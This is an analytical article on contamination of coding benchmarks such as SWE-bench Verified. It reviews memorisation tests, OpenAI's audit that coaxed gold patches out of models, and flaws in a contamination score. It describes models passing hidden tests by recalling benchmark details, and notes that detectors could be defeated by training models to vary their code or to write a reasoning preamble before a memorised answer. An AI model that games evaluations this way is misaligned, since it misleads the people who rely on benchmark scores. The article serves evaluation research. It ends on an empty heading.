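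A model can memorise a fixed function without having trained on the benchmark or the patch, because later copies of a project normally include its earlier fixes. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, found all 12 of Verified's projects and 78.9% of its gold patches in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models.

### Continuing from the line before the fix

The third test in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* leaves out the issue. The model receives the code before each block the gold patch changes and has to continue it. A problem counts as compromised if the model reproduces at least one changed block exactly.

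| Model | Problems with a verbatim match |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o (two versions) | 18.2% and 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% |
| o3-mini | 11.7% |

This is a demanding test for some fixes. In the username problem, nothing in the start of the validator class indicates that the pattern should end with `\Z` instead of the more common `$`. But other changed blocks may be a single predictable line, such as a standard import or a `return`. One matching block is enough, so a fix with several short blocks gives the model several chances to guess correctly. With three blocks and a 10% chance of guessing each, a model would match at least one about 27% of the time.

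Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified. Without results for code the models had not seen, the test cannot show how much of the 11.7% to 31.6% comes from memory. Opus 4's higher rate could mean it had memorised more fixes or was better at predicting code.

Wu and colleagues designed a prefix test that deals with both problems. They look for places where the next word is rare in other projects, recurs within the one being tested, and is hard for a small model to predict from the preceding code. They also test the model on repositories from after its training data ended. Suppose a model correctly guesses 10% of such words in repositories it has not seen. If its guesses are independent, it would get six or more of 20 right in an unseen repository only about 1% of the time, so six correct guesses would be good evidence that it had trained on that repository.

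However, this shows only that the model trained on the project, not that it memorised a given fix. Wu and colleagues infer exposure to the fix by checking whether the patched code was still in the project at the training cutoff. The prefix test also gave some false positives, about 90% of them for new repositories that had reused older code.

### Coaxing out the patch

OpenAI took a more direct approach in its February 2026 audit, asking models for the patches themselves. It gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, gold patch and tests for each problem in Verified, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could adapt its questions to the answers and write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the problem each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked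 that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

OpenAI published one example for each model:

| Model and problem | What the prompt revealed | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, django__django-11451 | The identifier, and that there should be no database query when `username` is `None` | The file, the function and the two lines that the gold patch adds |
| Claude Opus 4.5, astropy__astropy-13236 | The identifier, and that the change stops an automatic conversion of structured arrays | The file, the function, and the comment and code that the gold patch removes |
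| Gemini 3 Flash, django__django-11099 (the username problem) | The identifier | The changes in the gold patch, with line numbers |

GPT-5.2 wrote the same two lines as the gold patch but put them in the wrong place, although OpenAI describes its answer as the exact gold patch. The gold patch adds the lines after code that looks for the username under another field name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put them before that code, so a login that supplies the username this way would fail. The hint also revealed the username check in the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. The password check is better evidence of memory, because nothing in the prompt suggested it.

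Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a distinctive comment word for word, which is strong evidence that it had memorised that part of Astropy, an astronomy library. But the gold patch deletes the comment and the code below it, so both were in the project before the fix, and the model could have learned them without seeing the patch. In a normal run, it would find the same lines in the repository.

Gemini 3 Flash gave the most complete answer with the least help. It reproduced the patch more accurately than the issue. In its version of the issue text, the recommended pattern is the one Django eventually adopted, which starts with `^`, although Grosse had suggested `\A`.

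OpenAI's audit found that every model reproduced a gold patch or exact details of the problem description for some problems, but it does not report how many. GPT-5 could question each model up to 7,500 times (15 turns on each of 500 problems), and the published examples are among the strongest results. OpenAI also ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, where it found fewer and milder cases and no model produced a complete gold patch verbatim. Persistent questioning alone therefore does not seem to be enough to draw out a patch.

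### From coaxing to ordinary runs

Coaxing a patch out of a model shows that the model has memorised it, but nobody asks the model to remember anything in an ordinary run. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared the two situations for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, by counting the tasks on which the model stated a rule that appears only in the hidden tests. The model did so on 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) when prompted to list its instructions, and on 9 of 63 (14.3%) when simply solving the tasks. Using the first rate to estimate recall in normal use would overstate it more than threefold. The second rate may be too low, though, because a model can follow a remembered rule without mentioning it.

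The model might also have guessed some of these rules. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks give such ranges, although the model would still have to choose the same limits as the tests.

An ordinary run can also show whether an agent wrote code without the information it needed, because the log records what the agent had read before it wrote each line. *SaltBench* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 15 problems from Verified. On two of them, the agent wrote lines from the real fix before it had opened any file that could have shown them. This is closer to evidence of recall than a coaxed patch is, although short lines could still match because the agent arrived at the same code independently. Even if the agent did recall part of each fix, it solved neither problem within its limit of 40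 actions.

Familiarity with a project can help in ordinary runs even when the model does not remember the fix. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of a project's files, functions and variables with plausible alternatives, without changing how the code worked. GPT 5.1's success rate on Verified fell from 44.6% to 37.2%. On one Django problem, an agent facing more extensive changes took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch. The familiar names had mainly helped it find the right code faster.

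The same researchers also tested models' memory without giving them the repository. They gave models a problem's identifier and revealed the issue piece by piece, while human experts looked for correct details that were not yet in the prompt. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of Verified problems. These include file and function names, which a model can guess or know from the project. A smaller share, more than 18%, had details of the patch or tests, which are better evidence that models had memorised the fixes.

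### Does OpenAI's advice to switch benchmarks still stand?

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It cited contamination and tests that reject correct solutions, and concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect how much a model was exposed to the benchmark during training. OpenAI's audit is a good reason to distrust small differences in scores, but it does not establish that conclusion. It showed that models had memorised some patches, but it did not show how many problems they would have failed if they had not memorised them.

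OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but has since withdrawn that advice. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and a separate team of software engineers found them in 249. Some tests require details that are missing from the task description, while others let incomplete fixes pass.

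According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI has not recommended a specific replacement. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied the fix from the project's history. Both decisions are consistent with OpenAI's earlier finding that models had memorised less of Pro than of Verified.

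## What happened when the two signals were combined into one score?

OpenAI's questioning showed that models had memorised some gold patches, but not that they recall them in ordinary runs. *Cross-Context Verification*, published in March 2026, tries to detect recall from ordinary answers by combining code diversity and gold similarity into one score. Song reports that the score perfectly separated recalled solutions from reasoned ones on nine problems. The published data supports a much weaker conclusion, partly because the issue text states the fix in the two clearest cases of recall, so the model could have copied it from the prompt.

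### Nine problems with five sessions each

Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine problems from SWE-bench Verified, five times each, at temperature 0. The problems belonged to three groups:

- **Suspects:** django-11451, django-11099 (the username problem) and astropy-13236. OpenAI's audit had presented each as an example of memorisation, each time by a different model.
- **Faulty tests:** astropy-7606, where the gold patch itself fails in the benchmark's set-up, matplotlib-20488, whose tests fail unpredictably, and django-10097, whose tests require behaviour that the issue does not specify.
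- **Controls:** sklearn-14894, pytest-7571 and xarray-3151. Song knew of no contamination or faulty tests in these, and chose problems with solve rates below 50% on public leaderboards.

Every session was a new conversation, and the prompt contained only the issue text, without SWE-bench's optional hints, which come from the comments below an issue. In the runs that produced the scores, the model had to write a patch without access to the repository, so the only project code it had was whatever the issue quoted. In separate runs, Song applied the model's patches to a copy of the project, with later git history removed, and ran the tests.

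### How the score works

Song first measures how similar two patches are:

similarity = 0.4 × syntax-tree similarity + 0.3 × BLEU + 0.3 × edit similarity

Syntax-tree similarity depends on how many changes it takes to turn one program's tree into the other's, relative to the size of the trees. Edit similarity applies the same measure to characters. Song gives syntax-tree similarity the largest weight so that programs that differ only in names or layout count as the same solution.

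BLEU, a measure from machine translation, calculates the share of a text's words that also appear in a reference text, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score if the text is shorter than the reference. If a 60-word patch differs from the reference in two isolated words, the shares are 58/60, 55/59, 52/58 and 49/57, and BLEU is about 0.91.

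Five answers make ten pairs, and code diversity is one minus the average similarity of those pairs. If four answers were identical and the fifth had a similarity of 0.65 to each of them, six pairs would score 1 and four would score 0.65. The average would be 0.86 and the diversity 0.14.

For gold similarity, Song takes the average BLEU between the answers and the gold patch. The spread is the standard deviation of those five BLEU values. The contamination score combines all three quantities:

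score = 0.5 × gold similarity + 0.3 × (1 − code diversity) + 0.2 × (1 − spread)

These are the calculations for the username problem and for the control problem with the highest score:

- django-11099: 0.5 × 0.911 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.000) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.000) = 0.956
- pytest-7571: 0.5 × 0.414 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.581) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.018) = 0.529

A score of 0.8 or more counts as high, and a score from 0.6 to 0.8 as medium. Song chose the weights before seeing the results and gave gold similarity the most weight because reproducing the gold patch is the most direct sign of memorisation.

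### What Song found

The table gives the average for each problem. The last column comes from the separate runs with tests.

| Problem | Group | Code diversity | Gold similarity | Spread | Score | Tokens | Seconds | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | Suspect | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 154 | 4.5 | 5 of 5 |
| django-11099 | Suspect | 0.000 | 0.911 | 0.000 | 0.956 | 256 | 5.5 | 5 of 5 |
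| astropy-7606 | Faulty tests | 0.002 | 0.283 | 0.000 | 0.641 | 473 | 7.3 | 0 of 5 |
| pytest-7571 | Control | 0.581 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.529 | 1,084 | 17.0 | 0 of 5 |
| astropy-13236 | Suspect | 0.451 | 0.297 | 0.023 | 0.509 | 1,156 | 16.8 | 0 of 5 |
| xarray-3151 | Control | 0.714 | 0.394 | 0.129 | 0.457 | 1,424 | 21.4 | 0 of 5 |
| django-10097 | Faulty tests | 0.699 | 0.354 | 0.194 | 0.429 | 1,320 | 19.9 | 0 of 5 |
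| sklearn-14894 | Control | 0.592 | 0.211 | 0.112 | 0.406 | 1,164 | 16.5 | 0 of 5 |
| matplotlib-20488 | Faulty tests | 0.557 | 0.093 | 0.059 | 0.368 | 1,246 | 19.1 | 0 of 5 |

Song classifies the three highest-scoring problems as contaminated and the other six as genuine reasoning. Every contaminated problem outscores every genuine one, which Song calls perfect separation. The Mann–Whitney statistic U, which counts the pairs in which a genuine problem outscores a contaminated one, is therefore 0. There are 84 ways to choose three problems out of nine, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/84, or about 0.012.

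The scores also have a wide gap in the middle, with only astropy-7606 between 0.53 and 0.95. Song takes this as a sign that a model either recalls a solution completely or reasons its way to one, but concedes that three contaminated problems are too few to rule out intermediate cases.

Song's other marker of recall is the absence of visible reasoning, meaning written analysis of the problem before the answer. All 15 answers to the top three problems began with a patch, while all 30 answers to the others began with analysis. The answers without analysis also arrived about three times as fast, which Song attributes to the model retrieving a memory instead of computing a solution.

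Song concludes that a third of the earlier contamination labels were false positives, meaning one of the three suspects, astropy-13236. It scored only 0.509 and had five different solutions in five runs.

### Groups defined by the score

Song's published averages are enough to check most of these claims. The recalculations that follow are not in the paper.

The perfect separation is circular. Song's results table defines contaminated behaviour as a score of at least 0.6, so the contaminated problems necessarily have higher scores than the rest, which is the difference the statistical test is meant to detect. Nine random numbers would also give U = 0 and p = 1/84 if someone put the three highest in one group and the other six in another.

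Song could reply that visible reasoning divides the problems into the same two groups. That would avoid the circularity, but the test would then show only that answers without analysis have higher scores, not that the model had recalled them.

A fairer test uses the groups that Song chose before running the model. The suspect astropy-13236 scored lower than both astropy-7606 and pytest-7571, so U is 2 when the three suspects are compared with the other six problems. Of the 84 ways to choose three problems from the nine, four give a U of 2 or less, so the one-tailed p is 4/84, or about 0.048. Comparing the suspects only with the three controls gives U = 1 and p = 2/20, or 0.10. The suspects tend to score higher, but the evidence is much weaker than Song reports.

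The original labels do not show what Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised, because OpenAI's evidence concerned other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.5 for astropy-13236. A low score for Opus 4.6 therefore cannot show that the label for Opus 4.5 was false. Song partly accepts this, writing that contamination depends on the model and the time as well as the problem. A low score also does not rule out memorisation by Opus 4.6, because a model may have memorised a patch without recalling it in these runs.

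### Points for repetition

Identical answers always have zero diversity and zero spread. They therefore receive the full 0.3 and 0.2 for those two terms, whatever they say:

score for identical answers = 0.5 + 0.5 × gold similarity

A set of identical answers with no resemblance to the gold patch scores 0.5, and a gold similarity of 0.2 raises the score to the 0.6 threshold. A working solution can easily be that similar to the gold patch, since both change the same part of the same file.

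The spread term adds little information of its own. It contributed between 0.161 and 0.196 out of a possible 0.2 for the six problems that Song calls genuine, so each of them received at least 80% of the available points.

Had Song used a system like the one Thinking Machines modified, which always returns the same answer at temperature 0, all nine problems would have had zero diversity. Assuming that the fixed answer to each problem had the gold similarity that Song measured on average, the six genuine problems would have scored as follows:

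| Problem | Actual score | Score with one fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| pytest-7571 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| xarray-3151 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| django-10097 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| astropy-13236 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| sklearn-14894 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| matplotlib-20488 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Five of the six would pass the 0.6 threshold without any change in what the model had memorised. None would reach 0.8, so this affects the high category less than the medium one.

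Combining the signals also made little difference to the ranking. The two Django suspects have the highest gold similarity and the lowest diversity, so either signal alone would have identified them. The signals give clearly different results only for astropy-7606, which is seventh of nine in gold similarity but almost perfectly repetitive. It is classed as contaminated only because of the points for repetition. If the spread term is dropped and the other two weights keep their ratio of 5 to 3, its score falls from 0.641 to 0.551, which is still above the six genuine problems but no longer above the threshold.

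### Length, speed and visible reasoning

The repetitive answers were also much shorter, averaging 154, 256 and 473 tokens on the three problems, while the varied answers averaged between 1,084 and 1,424. A rule that flagged every problem whose answers averaged under 500 tokens would have flagged the same three.

Rounding noise is more likely to change a longer answer, and the varied answers were about four times as long on average. Most of the extra length was probably analysis written before the patch.

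Recall may cause short answers, since a model that remembers the patch has less reason to analyse the problem. But a model also has less to analyse when the problem is easy or the issue contains the fix. The nine averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Response time depended almost entirely on answer length, so it is not the independent support that Song takes it to be. A straight line of about 1.8 seconds plus 13.5 seconds per thousand tokens accounts for 99% of the variation in the nine average times. For the three repetitive problems, the line predicts 3.9, 5.3 and 8.2 seconds, and the actual times were 4.5, 5.5 and 7.3. The answers Song attributes to memory were therefore about as fast as any other answers of their length. This is expected, because a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether it is recalling or reasoning.

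Visible reasoning is harder to dismiss, because the model could in principle have analysed the problem and still given the same patch every time. Song therefore argues that visible reasoning measures something different from diversity. But the two are linked, because a model that writes more before the patch has more chances to arrive at a different patch.

Song's rule for detecting visible reasoning uses the first 100 tokens of an answer. An answer counts as having no reasoning if it starts with a patch and is shorter than 300 tokens in total. It counts as full reasoning if it opens with a phrase such as "Looking at" or "Let me analyze". Song reports that the rule classified all 45 runs correctly. However, the answers to astropy-7606 averaged 473 tokens, so at least one exceeded the 300-token limit and would not have counted as having no reasoning under the rule as stated.

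The claimed 100% accuracy also measures agreement with the contamination score, since Song had no independent record of which answers the model recalled. And a model can recall something while visibly reasoning, as GPT-5.2 did with the `edit_only` parameter.

### Two issues that state their fix

The evidence for recall comes mainly from django-11451 and django-11099, the only two problems with high scores. In both, the issue text specifies what to write.

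The first comes from a Django ticket about unnecessary database queries during login. Augustin, in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, quotes the existing function and marks the place where the username and password may both be missing. The ticket then suggests adding two lines:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The gold patch uses this condition, which OpenAI got GPT-5.2 to produce from a short hint. But in an ordinary run, the model receives the complete condition, the line after it and the code around them, so it can produce the gold patch by following the ticket exactly. One would therefore expect Claude's five identical answers and gold similarity of 1.000 from a model that had never seen the patch but could follow a suggestion.

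A match on this problem is almost equally probable with and without recall, so it barely changes the odds of recall. Repeated matches add no further evidence, because copying from the same prompt gives the same answer each time.

The username problem may even point away from recall of the gold patch. Grosse proposed a pattern that starts with `\A`, and Django adopted one that starts with `^`. Claude's five identical answers had a gold similarity of 0.911, whereas verbatim recall of the gold patch would have given 1. Claude may have copied `\A` from the issue in both validators. Such a patch would pass the tests, as all five of Claude's did, and two isolated differences in a 60-word patch would lower BLEU to about 0.91.

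The other sources from which a model could have memorised the fix also contain `^`. Debian's *validators.py*, a copy of the released Django code, has the same pattern as the gold patch, so a model that had memorised this later code instead of the patch should also write `^`. Claude's prompt contained only one of the two working patterns, the one with `\A`, and did not include the comment explaining why the contributor went back to `^`.

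This is an inference, because Song does not print the answers. A patch also includes line numbers and some unchanged lines around each edit, and a mismatch there could lower BLEU too. Checking the first character of the pattern in the five saved answers would show whether the inference is correct.

Song's introduction cites Aleithan and colleagues on solution leakage, but the criteria for choosing the nine problems do not exclude issues that state their fix. Both high scores may therefore be false alarms caused by this leakage. Claude may well have memorised the two patches, but these runs cannot show that it did.

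### Failed attempts count as reasoning

Claude failed all 30 runs on the six problems that Song classifies as genuine reasoning, and in 22 of those runs its patch could not be applied to the project's files. By contrast, it solved the two Django suspects in all ten runs.

The comparison is therefore between two easy problems with a stated fix and six that the model failed. Wrong answers usually vary more than right ones, so the difference in diversity would be likely even if the model recalled nothing. Song's selection criteria made that difference more likely, because they required low solve rates for the controls but not for the suspects. To show that reasoning produces varied answers, the study needed some problems that the model solved without recall.

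The remaining problem, astropy-7606, is the opposite case: the answers were nearly identical, and all of them failed. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, possibly from an online discussion. However, none of the five patches from the separate runs could be applied. A solution written for the real project would probably fit some version of its code, though perhaps not the one in the benchmark. The model may instead have made the same wrong guess each time about code it could not see.

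Song also gives this problem a high score for faulty tests, using a second formula:

test-flaw score = 0.4 × (1 − share of answers in the largest group with the same test results) + 0.4 × share of answers that look correct but fail + 0.2 × code diversity

The formula gives astropy-7606 a score of 0.400. Song then corrects for repeated answers that differ from the gold patch by replacing the last term with 0.2 × (1 − gold similarity), and reports a new score of 0.762. This cannot be right, because the new term can add at most 0.2. With the published gold similarity of 0.283, the corrected score is about 0.543.

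The paper presents astropy-7606 as a success for its system of separate analysts. Three Claude sessions each analysed one group of problems without seeing the others' conclusions, and a fourth combined their results. One analyst had called the problem a pure test flaw, and another noticed its contamination score of 0.641. The separation may have helped reveal the disagreement, but it does not make the score more reliable. Song reports that the analysts' numbers agreed completely, which is unsurprising when they apply the same formula to the same data.

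### Where the method could still help

Cross-Context Verification has advantages over the older tests. It needs only five answers per problem and does not require token probabilities or control over training. Each session starts afresh, so an earlier answer cannot influence a later one. Using diversity as well as gold similarity could also catch a memorised solution that differs from the gold patch. Song believes the model had memorised such a solution to astropy-7606.

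Withholding the repository is potentially the most useful part of the design. If an issue does not state its fix, a model that cannot see the code should seldom write a long patch that matches the gold patch. If it did so in five separate sessions, with the same arbitrary names and comments, memorisation would be by far the best explanation, and the high score would be justified. This did not happen on any of the nine problems.

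Song says that the two memorised Django patches were precise enough to apply even though Claude had not seen the repository. For the username problem, this is some evidence of memory, because a patch normally includes unchanged lines around each edit and the issue does not quote them. But Claude could know those lines from any copy of Django, including one from before the fix. Song also classifies the five patches for astropy-13236 as genuine reasoning, even though all of them could be applied too.

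*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) also provides some support for the idea that a model gives varied answers when it has nothing to recall. The study used 30 newly written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. When the same Claude model reviewed one of them in two separate sessions, the errors it found overlapped by only 52% on average. The planted errors were new, so the model could not have memorised a list of them. But the model was listing errors rather than writing patches, and the sessions used the default temperature instead of 0, so the result is weak evidence of how much two correct patches for a simple bug should differ.

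### Stated limits and later work

Song acknowledges that the study covers nine problems, one model and one programming language, and that the 0.6 threshold needs testing on a larger sample. Song also acknowledges that testing the visible-reasoning rule on the data that suggested it is circular. A developer could defeat that rule by training a model to write an analysis before a memorised answer, or defeat the diversity test by training it to vary the surface of its code. Song does not discuss the lengths of the answers, the fixes stated in the two Django tickets or the fact that every supposedly genuine attempt failed.

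One of the findings that inspired the method has since weakened. Song had reported that Claude was better at finding errors in a fresh session than in the session that produced the work, scoring 4.0 points higher on F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. In an updated version of the study, *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) excluded one set of results after finding that 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The advantage over a single review in the original session then fell to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant, though a fresh session still did better than a second review in the original session. The correction removes some of the indirect support for the method, but it does not change any of the contamination scores because these experiments concern reviewing.

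*When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026) says it does not rely on the conclusions of Song's three earlier papers, including *Cross-Context Verification*. It also cites a revised version of the contamination paper, so some of the March figures may have changed.

In March, Song wrote that an extension to 30 benchmark problems was under way. No results from it appear to have been published by early December. The 30 items in the October study are the programs, tutorials and scripts with planted errors, so they do not test whether the contamination score works on more benchmark problems.

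## Can a model use a remembered solution without either signal showing it?

Yes, because code diversity and gold similarity both depend on repeated code, and a model can benefit from its training data without repeating much of it. It may remember how a solution works and write it differently, or remember only one name that the hidden tests require. A model may also have trained on a solution without storing it, so exposure does not imply recall.

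### Exposure that leaves no trace in the answers

*No Memorization, No Detection* planted known leaks in the training data of small models and checked whether CDD could find them. CDD flags a problem when repeated samples nearly match the model's temperature-0 output. The study used open Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and tested them on HumanEval and two sets of mathematics problems. It used 100 HumanEval problems as ordinary training data and 32 as leaks, and kept 32 out of training for comparison. Each leaked problem and its solution appeared 1, 5 or 10 times in the data. The models went through the data three times, so they saw even a single copy three times.

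The study compared three ways of fine-tuning. Two used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. These amounted to less than 0.2% of the model's parameters at rank 8 and 4% to 6% at rank 256. The third, full fine-tuning, adjusted every parameter.

These are the accuracies on HumanEval for the largest model, where guessing gives 50%:

| Fine-tuning | Copies of each leak | CDD | Perplexity | Min-k% Prob |
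|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5 | 50% | 56% | 55% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 50% | 59% | 64% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5 | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Full | 1 | 52% | 64% | 73% |
| Full | 5 | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Full | 10 | 72% | 100% | 100% |

The two mathematics benchmarks bring the total to 27 conditions. The study treats an accuracy above 55% as better than chance. CDD passed that mark in 7 conditions, perplexity in 26 and Min-k% Prob in 25. With one copy of each leak, CDD's accuracy never exceeded 53% on any benchmark.

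### Learning without settling on one answer

One of the leaked HumanEval problems asks for a function that counts the even and odd digits of a number. After rank-8 training with ten copies, the model's temperature-0 output and a random sample were different programs, both wrong. After rank-256 training, the two outputs were the same correct program, and CDD can detect only this second case.

CDD's accuracy improved only in conditions where training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, fell below a fairly sharp threshold of about 0.5, and not in all of those. On school mathematics problems, rank-8 training with ten copies cut the largest model's loss from 2.35 to 1.26. The model had clearly learned something, but CDD's accuracy was 50.5%. Training for 20 passes instead of 3 raised CDD's accuracy to 92%, as did using rank 256 with 3 passes.

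*No Memorization, No Detection* concludes that CDD's accuracy depends on the absolute number of parameters that training can adjust, but its own results don't fully support this. Full fine-tuning of the smallest model adjusts 70 million parameters, almost three times as many as rank-256 training of the largest. Yet with ten copies of the school mathematics problems, CDD's accuracy was 50% on the smallest model and 92% on the largest. The task matters as well. After full fine-tuning of the largest model on ten copies of competition mathematics problems, CDD was right 51% of the time and perplexity 98%.

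CDD failed to detect exposure in these cases, but there was probably no recall to detect. In the printed examples, the models below the threshold gave wrong answers that differed from run to run, so they seem to have had no stored solution to use.

### Why perplexity did well here and badly before

When *Generalization or Memorization* introduced CDD, perplexity's AUC was no better than guessing. The small-model study's thresholds explain a little of the improvement. Instead of the usual fixed threshold of 0.01 for CDD, the study used the one that maximised the share of leaked problems flagged minus the share of clean problems flagged. It set this threshold on the same problems it used to report accuracy. It also used optimal thresholds for perplexity and Min-k% Prob. An auditor could not set thresholds this way without already knowing which problems had leaked.

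Choosing the threshold afterwards makes even a useless score look informative. With 32 leaked and 32 clean problems, random scores would average about 57% accuracy. Perplexity's results of 53%, 56% and 59% in the table are therefore no real evidence that it works in those conditions. CDD gained little from having its threshold chosen this way because most of its scores were zero.

But thresholds cannot explain the larger difference, because AUC does not depend on a threshold. With ten copies of each HumanEval leak, perplexity's AUC for the largest model was 0.66 after rank-8 training and 1.0 after the other two methods. The difference more likely comes from the text being scored. The small-model study measured perplexity on the problem statement, which the model had trained on word for word. *Generalization or Memorization* measured it on the reference solution, and some of its models had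 trained on a different version of that solution. That paper also used two families of models, whose perplexities may differ for reasons unrelated to leaks.

A familiar problem statement is evidence that the model trained on the problem, but not that it stored the answer. A model could assign high probability to the text of a GitHub issue without having trained on the fix.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to current coding models, which have far more than 410 million parameters. Larger models usually memorise more, so CDD might miss fewer cases. But the study repeated the leaked examples in a small fine-tuning set, whereas a benchmark solution in ordinary training data is one text among billions. The study warns against extending its findings to larger models.

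### Training on a solution and still failing

Earlier work had found that a model can fail a problem even when the solution was in its training data. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections of training data for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They counted a solution as seen if some program in the data matched it perfectly in text or in syntax-tree structure.

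Exposure to solutions during training clearly helped StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters. It solved 71.2% of the MBPP problems whose solutions were in its training data and 33.8% of the rest. A model of similar size with different training data solved only 11.5% of the problems StarCoderBase had seen, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, so those problems were not simply easier.

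Even so, StarCoderBase failed 30 of the 104 seen problems. One asks for the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on. The training data contained at least ten programs similar to the reference solution, which subtracts 2 at each step, but StarCoderBase added up every whole number below n. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble understanding the description, in which case the prompt may have failed to elicit a solution the model had stored.

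Some of the 30 failures may have occurred simply because the match was wrong. One reference solution counts numbers greater than or equal to zero, but the search found a "perfect" structural match that counts numbers less than or equal to zero, because the syntax measure ignored the direction of the comparison.

### The same logic in different code

In the cases so far, the model had little or nothing to recall. The more serious problem for gold similarity is a model that reproduces what a program does without reproducing its text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* looked for this in four open models and five programming languages, using functions of 10 to 50 lines from the models' training data. Another model first selected functions with meaningful logic, such as specific business rules. The test works as follows:

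1. Give the model the function's name, its parameters and some of the code before it, but no description of what the function should do.
2. Have a coding agent create ten inputs for the original function, including any files or settings that it reads.
3. Run the original and the model's version on each input, and compare the returned values, errors, printed output and any changes to data or files.
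4. Calculate the functional similarity:

functional similarity = inputs on which both versions behave identically ÷ inputs tested

The study requires at least eight usable inputs that together run 80% of the original's lines and produce at least two different results. Without the last condition, two functions that always return nothing useful could count as equivalent.

A high score could come from a good guess, so the researchers gave the same prompt to a copy of the model saved before the training stage that included the functions. They counted a function as functionally memorised only if the later model scored at least 0.8, the earlier copy scored below 0.8, and the later model's text differed enough from the original to have a BLEU score below 0.75.

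Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and language, while 0.3% to 1.0% were memorised almost word for word. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model reproduced the fixed values that a function assigned to particular cities. Its code had a BLEU score of only 0.26 but behaved like the original on 80% of inputs. The earlier copy's code did not behave like the original on any input.

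Comparing text would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged for this Olmo model. Low gold-patch similarity is therefore poor evidence that a model did not use remembered logic. Text comparison also produced false positives, since 66.9% of the functions it flagged were not functionally equivalent to the originals.

It is debatable whether all of this counts as memorisation. For each Python function that Olmo reproduced in behaviour but not in text, the training data held an average of 83 programs with similar meaning but different text, compared with about 14 for other functions. With 83 versions to learn from, a model might have stored one particular solution or learned the usual way to do the job. The comparison with the earlier copy does not settle this, because the later model had also trained on other code that may have made it better at programming. The test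 can also miss memorisation that both copies share, because some of the functions were already in the earlier copy's training data.

The execution test in this form would not work on SWE-bench, because every correct patch has to behave like the gold patch on the hidden tests and the issue describes that behaviour. The study avoided this problem by withholding any description, so the model had to get the logic from somewhere else.

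Running the code is also slow, at two to five minutes per function. The best of the faster methods had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether two functions were equivalent. On one set of Python functions, it found 68% of the equivalent pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Text measures found 26% to 29% at the same false-alarm rate. But only about 2% of the pairs were equivalent, so about four in ten of the judge's flags would be wrong.

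The study took one answer per function at temperature 0, so it does not show whether a diversity test would also miss these cases. A model that rewrites a remembered function the same way every time would have low code diversity, and CDD might detect it. If the model writes a new version each time, neither signal would show that it remembered the function.

### One remembered name

A model may need to recall only one detail to pass. The clearest example is the parameter `edit_only`, which GPT-5.2 remembered. The hidden tests require it, but the issue does not explicitly ask for it, so a working solution without that name would probably have failed. The reasoning that OpenAI published also mentions that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

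A single remembered name barely affects gold similarity. Suppose the gold patch adds 14 lines, the model's patch adds 15, and they share only the line that introduces the parameter. Their added-line overlap is 1 ÷ 28, or about 4%. If the model writes its other 14 lines differently in every run, its code diversity will be high. Both signals would then suggest problem-solving, even though the model passed only because it remembered the parameter's name.

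This is partly hypothetical, because OpenAI does not print the patch that GPT-5.2 wrote, and the rest of it may have been new or also remembered. But the example shows the problem with measuring recall by the amount of matching code. Passing the test can depend on one remembered word, which barely affects the score.

Varied wording and a reasoned preamble can both accompany recall.

### Sampling that breaks up a memory

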